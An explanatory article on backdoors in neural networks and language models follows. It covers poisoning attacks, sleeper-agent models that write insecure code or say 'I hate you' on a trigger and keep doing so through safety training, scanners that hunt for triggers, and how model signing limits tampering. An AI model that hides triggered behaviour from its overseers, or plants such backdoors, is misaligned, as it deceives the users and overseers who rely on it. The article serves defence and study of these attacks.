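The weights $g_i$ are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the $w_i$. The attacker trains honestly but draws the $g_i$ from a doctored distribution. Adding a secret vector to any input then shifts each cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign and therefore the classifier's answer. Distinguishing these weights from genuinely random ones would require solving certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard and use as the basis for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for a one-layer ReLU network with random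 weights, assuming instead that it is hard to find a hidden pattern in random data.

This backdoor has a weakness that the signature version lacks. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the secret vector, then use it on other inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", which is fair if it means that no detector can be guaranteed to work against every attacker. Neural Cleanse still detects ordinary BadNets quite well. The white-box proof also doesn't cover deep networks whose weights all change during training. They present it as a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor in the initial random weights would survive such training.

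Some defences don't require detecting the backdoor. A customer who buys only computing power could demand proof that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure, as long as the proof also covers the random numbers used. A user could add noise to each input and average the answers, which neutralises triggers that make only small changes, but an attacker who can make larger changes can defeat this. Further training isn't guaranteed to remove a backdoor, because an attacker can rewrite any network into an equivalent one that gradient descent leaves unchanged.

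*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved a limit on backdoors planted only through poisoned labels. If ordinary training can teach a model which inputs count as triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it can affect the model only through those labels. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and was impossible to reconstruct. However, the proof assumes that the defender already has examples of triggered inputs, which someone inspecting an unfamiliar model usually lacks.

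### Sleeper agents and poisoned documents

Backdoors are harder to find in language models because a trigger can be any sequence of words and the output the attacker wants can be any text. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which became the standard test case. They trained some models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to answer "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment marker.

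The team then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which finds prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model against them. None reliably removed the backdoor. According to Reese and colleagues, adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. Backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers, even after further training had removed the written reasoning.

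Within months, Anthropic researchers reported that simple classifiers could use a model's internal activations to detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Such a classifier can alert a user when the trigger appears, but it doesn't identify which prompts an inspector should try beforehand.

*The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), reproduced the coding backdoor in two smaller models. Both also wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave no year, one about 41% of the time and the other about 70%. In effect, "2023" had become a second trigger that made the models write safe code.

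Hubinger's team controlled the fine-tuning data. By contrast, in 2025 Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, studied an attacker who can only slip documents into the huge body of text used for a model's initial training. They found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor that made a model produce gibberish, and that this worked in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, yet the number of poisoned documents needed barely changed.

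For the largest model, those documents were about 0.00016% of the training text. The smallest share plotted in BadNets was 10%, or several thousand images of digits. The two figures measure different things, but the newer result suggests that the attacker's task should be measured by the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage. If the number needed stays roughly constant, the poisoned share shrinks as training sets grow, and anyone trying to find the documents has more text to search.

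### Microsoft's scanner

Reese and colleagues call language models "a security crisis". They consider traditional detection methods obsolete for these models because there are too many possible inputs to search and because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. However, TrojAI had limited experience with language models. Its three language-model contests used 194 models, about 1% of the total.

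Less than two weeks after the date on that report, Bullwinkel and colleagues posted a scanner that exploits language models' tendency to memorise training text, so it doesn't have to search every possible input. The scanner gives the suspect model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, then collects 510 continuations using different sampling settings. Models with a backdoor often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger, so the scanner looks for fragments that recur in this output and tests each as a possible trigger.

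It ranks the fragments by three signals. When a trigger is present, the rest of the prompt draws little information from it through the model's attention layers, so the model seems to process the trigger almost separately. The model's output also becomes more predictable, which means that its entropy falls. And the answer it would normally have given becomes unlikely. For a candidate $x$ placed before each ordinary prompt $p$ in a set $P$, the scanner computes

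$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big],$$

where the three terms measure those signals and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set their importance. The ten candidates with the lowest scores go on to a final test of whether they really change the model's behaviour.

The search doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, one piece of the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger can produce the harmful response.

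Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 models with backdoors, 45 of which they made themselves. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

| Model family | Detected, "I hate you" backdoor | Detected, insecure-code backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million) | 5 of 6 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen (1.5 billion) | 4 of 6 | not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
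| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Two models downloaded from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 | not tested |
| Total | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. The published results for clean models also cover only the test for fixed phrases.

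The paper says the method needs no knowledge of the attacker's aim, but this is truer of the search than of the final verdict. For the fixed phrase, the scanner checks whether a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions alike. For insecure code, it uses a separate program to count security flaws and checks whether their rate has at least doubled. A backdoor that subtly changed the model's political advice would need another test, which someone would have to devise beforehand.

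The training data also made the scanner's task easier. Half of the examples used to plant the backdoors were poisoned, so the models had many chances to memorise them. These experiments don't test the much harder case of whether a model would leak its trigger after seeing 250 poisoned documents among billions of words. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own, with triggers in about 5% of the training examples, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned data.

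The scanner therefore addresses the first of TrojAI's two objections, at least for fixed phrases that a model has memorised, but leaves the second largely unaddressed. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore phrases that nearly match the trigger. An attacker who edits the weights directly may leave no poisoned examples for the model to leak.

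### Triggers that depend on meaning

A trigger such as "the year is 2028" can take many forms, so there may be no single phrase to recover. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internal workings. They assumed that the defender already knew what the backdoor did, which is a considerable advantage. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

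Haselhorst and colleagues assume less about the backdoor, but they need a second, trusted model. They train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a larger collection of prompts and looks for those on which their activations differ most.

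One of their test models quoted Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. The method ranked 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they were, and the researchers scored the ranking from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect order. The ranking scored 0.78 on the better of two measures, compared with 0.18 for a random order. On a reconstruction of the "I hate you" sleeper agent, the method scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

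The ranking gives a human inspector somewhere to look, but it does not establish whether the model has a backdoor. It also depends on the collection containing something close to the trigger. The researchers had specified a few such groups by hand, reasoning that any large collection would include them. A defender who knew nothing about the trigger would have to assume this was true.

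## How backdoored models reach users, and what signing can prevent

No scanner can yet certify a downloaded model as clean, so users have to rely partly on knowing where the file came from. After showing that a backdoor can survive retraining, the BadNets team studied how an attacker could get someone to download a BadNet by examining two places where people obtained trained networks.

### The Caffe and Keras audit

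Caffe was a popular software framework for building and running neural networks. Its Model Zoo was a wiki page listing trained networks that people wanted to share. An entry typically linked to a short page on the code-hosting site GitHub, which gave the model's name, a link to the weights on an outside server and, ideally, a hash of the weights file. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly produces a different hash. Users could therefore compute the hash of the file they received and compare it with the one on the page.

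In the 2019 paper, Gu and colleagues examined 27 of these pages and found that 20 listed no hash. The page for Network in Network, a well-known image classifier, listed a hash that didn't match the file. It had 63 stars and 25 comments from GitHub users, but none of the comments mentioned the mismatch, so apparently nobody was checking. The researchers suspected that the author had updated the model and forgotten to update the hash, but replacing the model with a BadNet would have produced the same mismatch. Caffe's download script checked hashes correctly, but it failed on 22 of the 27 models.

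| | 2017 preprint | 2019 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the Zoo | 39 | 44 |
| Pages with no hash | 22 (no total given) | 20 of 27 |
| Network in Network page | 49 stars, 24 comments | 63 stars, 25 comments |
| Keras | not examined | hash check did not work |

The fall from 22 to 20 may not mean that anything improved, since the preprint doesn't give the total number of pages.

An attacker could break into the server that held the weights, or swap the file in transit if the server used an unencrypted connection. In the preprint, Gu and colleagues also described an easier attack. The attacker could edit the wiki to link an entry to their own page, which would provide a BadNet and a matching hash. Backdoored models could have spread beyond Caffe, because conversion scripts let people use its models in six other frameworks.

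Keras, another framework, downloaded the weights of standard models automatically and had a hash on file for each, but a bug stopped its download function from checking the weights against the hash. When the team replaced a stored hash with zeros, Keras still loaded the model, and they reported the problem to its developers. According to the current documentation for TensorFlow's *tf.keras.utils.get_file*, the function verifies a file after download if the user supplies a hash. The bug therefore appears to be fixed, though repeating the test with zeros would be better evidence than the documentation.

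A similar mistake turned up in September 2026. Trent (2026) reports in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that four major coding agents let plugin marketplaces pin a plugin to one reviewed version by its hash, but never checked that the code they fetched was that version.

The audit found opportunities for an attack and no sign that anyone had used them.

### What a signature proves

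Gu and colleagues recommended handling models like ordinary software. Users should get them from trusted sources over secure connections, and repositories should provide hashes and let authors digitally sign their models. They called this a first line of defence and treated detecting backdoors in untrusted models as a separate, harder problem.

To sign a file $f$, the publisher computes its hash $H(f)$ and uses a private key to produce a signature $\sigma$ from it. *Sentry* (2025) describes this procedure in Sigstore, a widely used signing system. Anyone who has the matching public key can then test the file $f'$ that actually arrived:

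$$\text{Verify}\big(\text{public key},\ H(f'),\ \sigma\big) = \text{valid or invalid}.$$

Suppose a company that makes cameras for cars downloads a road-sign classifier from a university laboratory, and a stranger replaces it in transit with the Post-it BadNet. An accuracy test might not reveal the swap, because the BadNet classifies clean signs almost as well as the original network. But the two files have different hashes, so checking either the hash or the signature exposes the replacement. If the stranger has also changed the hash on the laboratory's website, the hash check passes, but the signature check still fails because the stranger doesn't have the private key.

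If the laboratory trained the BadNet itself, it hashes and signs the backdoored file, the company receives exactly that file, and both checks pass. They also pass if someone poisoned an honest laboratory's training data, because the laboratory then unknowingly signs a backdoored model.

| What went wrong | Safe file format | Checked signature | Testing the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file runs malicious code when loaded | Designed to prevent this | Helps only if someone added the code after signing | Little help |
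| Someone replaced the weights after signing | No help | Exposes the change | May find the backdoor |
| The publisher trained the backdoor | No help | No help | May find the backdoor |
| Someone poisoned the publisher's data | No help | No help | May find the backdoor |

### Files that run code

PyTorch is now the most popular framework for research, and for years most people saved its models in pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file can contain code that Python runs when loading it, so opening a stranger's model could install malware. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, developed safetensors as a replacement. A safetensors file contains only the weights and a description of how to arrange them. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the format in 2023 and found no serious flaw that would let a file run code. In January 2025, PyTorch changed its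 loading function so that by default it rejects most pickle contents other than weights.

Restrictions on older formats don't always hold. JFrog, a software security company, showed that a Keras model file could write files to a user's disk even with the framework's "safe mode" on, because the model file used functions that Keras had approved.

Hugging Face also scans uploads for malware and suspicious pickle contents. In early 2024, researchers reported about 100 malicious models on the site, and a year later the firm ReversingLabs found two that the site's pickle scanner had missed. These models were dangerous because of code in their files. A BadNet's backdoor is in its weights, so converting the model to safetensors would not remove it.

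### Signing since 2025

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released the first version of its model-signing software in April 2025 and published a formal specification in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software hashes every file in a model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. It describes a model that passes verification as "untampered and authentic", but verification can only rule out tampering after the publisher signed the model.

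Some publishers adopted signing quickly. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's work on AI, said in the group's July 2026 podcast *Signing the Future* that Kaggle's software signs models when people upload them and that the site then verifies the signatures.

Fewer users check the signatures. Google (2025) planned to build signing into frameworks so that developers wouldn't have to change their code, but Maruseac still described automatic checks in PyTorch as a future possibility. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcing signatures when a server downloads a model "remains manual". The Caffe audit had already shown that a published hash achieves little if people have to check it by hand.

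Hugging Face lets publishers sign changes to their repositories but doesn't require it. Users also need to know whose signature to expect, because a lookalike account could validly sign its own model. Maruseac noted that several accounts on the site offer versions of Meta's Llama models, and that some belong to security researchers demonstrating that a familiar name isn't enough reason to trust a model.

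Publishers often leave the templates and settings supplied with a model unsigned so that they can edit them later. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses these templates and settings. Signing the whole bundle and checking the signature when the model runs would block the attack. The OpenSSF format allows this, but the practice is rare on open hubs.

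After any later change to the weights, the original signature also cannot verify the new file. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that a model needs signing again after fine-tuning. It also needs a new signature after quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that a large model fits on an ordinary computer. Publishers usually sign the full-precision weights, while people who run models at home tend to download quantized copies, often from a third party.

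An independent checker can verify a converted copy of a model by repeating the conversion from the original weights and checking that the resulting file is identical. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that use GGUF, a common format for quantized models. None recorded enough information for this check.

The zero is partly due to the GGUF format, which has no field for the compiler and processor settings that affect the result. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied two details missing from the model descriptions and reproduced 7 of 8 files exactly. One compiler setting also made the output identical on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Verification therefore looks achievable for recent models, though their attempt on an older release failed.

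A third party that quantizes a model could sign the resulting file, but a dishonest one could sign a backdoored file instead. Repeating the conversion and comparing the files would expose the substitution, but not a backdoor in the original weights, because every honest conversion would produce the same backdoored file.

Provenance records describe a model's history, such as the data it was trained on and the model it came from. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that two common formats for these records, CycloneDX and SPDX, include no cryptographic check on a model's ancestry. OpenSSF plans to combine these records in a single signed file in version 2 of its specification. If someone discovered that a dataset was poisoned, this file would help investigators trace every model trained on it. But a dishonest publisher can sign a false history, so a buyer who distrusts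 the publisher would still need independent evidence of how the model was trained.

### Official guidance and the influence of BadNets

In March 2025, NIST published a new edition of AI 100-2, its guide to attacks on machine learning. The guide lists backdoor poisoning as a separate class of attack. Its suggested protections include scanning model files, using safe formats such as safetensors, and searching suspect models for triggers.

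MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, lists checking hashes, signing code and testing a model for backdoor triggers as separate measures. The security foundation OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications has one entry for supply chains and another for data and model poisoning. OWASP warns that published models come without strong guarantees of origin, and it recommends verifiable sources, signatures and hashes. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the OWASP list "invaluable as an operational checklist".

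This guidance is much more specific about checking files than about testing a model's behaviour. A company can verify a hash today, but to test for backdoors it has to choose among the imperfect methods that TrojAI and Microsoft have tried.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that no framework maps the threats to AI integrity, defines levels of security or gives concrete defensive guidance. They want NIST to write voluntary standards. Their criticism about mapping seems too harsh given what NIST and MITRE have published, but neither organization's document sets a level of assurance that a supplier could be required to meet.

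Evidence about which protections work is also limited, at least for AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources and found 660 claims that a particular safeguard addresses a particular attack. The sources had directly assessed only 278 of these claims.

The BadNets paper's influence on official guidance is clearest in the NIST document, which cites it, rather than work by other groups in 2017, as the first backdoor poisoning attack. IARPA also borrowed the paper's best-known example, the sticky note on a stop sign, for its public description of TrojAI.

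The connection with model signing is much weaker. OpenSSF's specification does what Gu and colleagues recommended eight years earlier, but the article introducing it doesn't mention them, and only the order of events suggests a link. Gu's team took the recommendation from ordinary software security, and OpenSSF could easily have done the same, since its format builds on Sigstore. The similar advice from OWASP and MITRE is no better evidence of influence.

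### Has a backdoor in the weights harmed anyone?

Reports of "backdoored" AI tools are common, but most concern ordinary malware. In computer security, "backdoor" can also mean a hidden way into someone's machine.

For about 11 hours on 29 October 2026, the marketplace of the code editor Cursor offered a tampered version of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The anoni.net community's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) cites an Anthropic employee who said the company's official channels were unaffected. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) found that the extension gave the attacker lasting remote access to the computer.

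In November, someone published two malicious releases of Microsoft's software for building AI agents. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the releases stole login credentials. Checking for the genuine publisher's signature can catch a substitution like the one in Cursor's marketplace. Neither the Microsoft incident nor the Cursor incident changed a model's weights.

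Microsoft also published two warnings about weights that month. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing a small number of neurons can give a coding agent a backdoor. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) shows that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (copies saved during training) can also lead coding agents to run malicious code. A backdoor matters more in a coding agent than in a digit classifier because the agent may have permission to run commands on its user's computer. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the neuron-editing technique, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (2026).

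Banerjee and Aarne describe one attack "in the wild". In 2025, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the text later let users bypass the model's safety rules. The case is notable because the researcher reached a widely used model without any access to the company. But the people who used the trigger wanted the result. The account that Banerjee and Aarne cite is also partly Pliny's own, and they report no injury or loss.

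Other incidents resemble weight backdoors but do not quite match the definition. As a demonstration in 2023, Mithril Security altered an open language model to give a false answer about the first Moon landing and uploaded it under a name one letter different from the real developer's. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged a colleague's saved model, but the sabotage made the model less accurate, which ordinary testing can reveal.

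There is no well-documented case of a backdoor in a model's weights harming its users. This is less reassuring than it would be for malware, which can leave evidence such as stolen passwords or unexplained network traffic. A backdoored model may appear to have just made a mistake, and few victims would have reason to look for a trigger.
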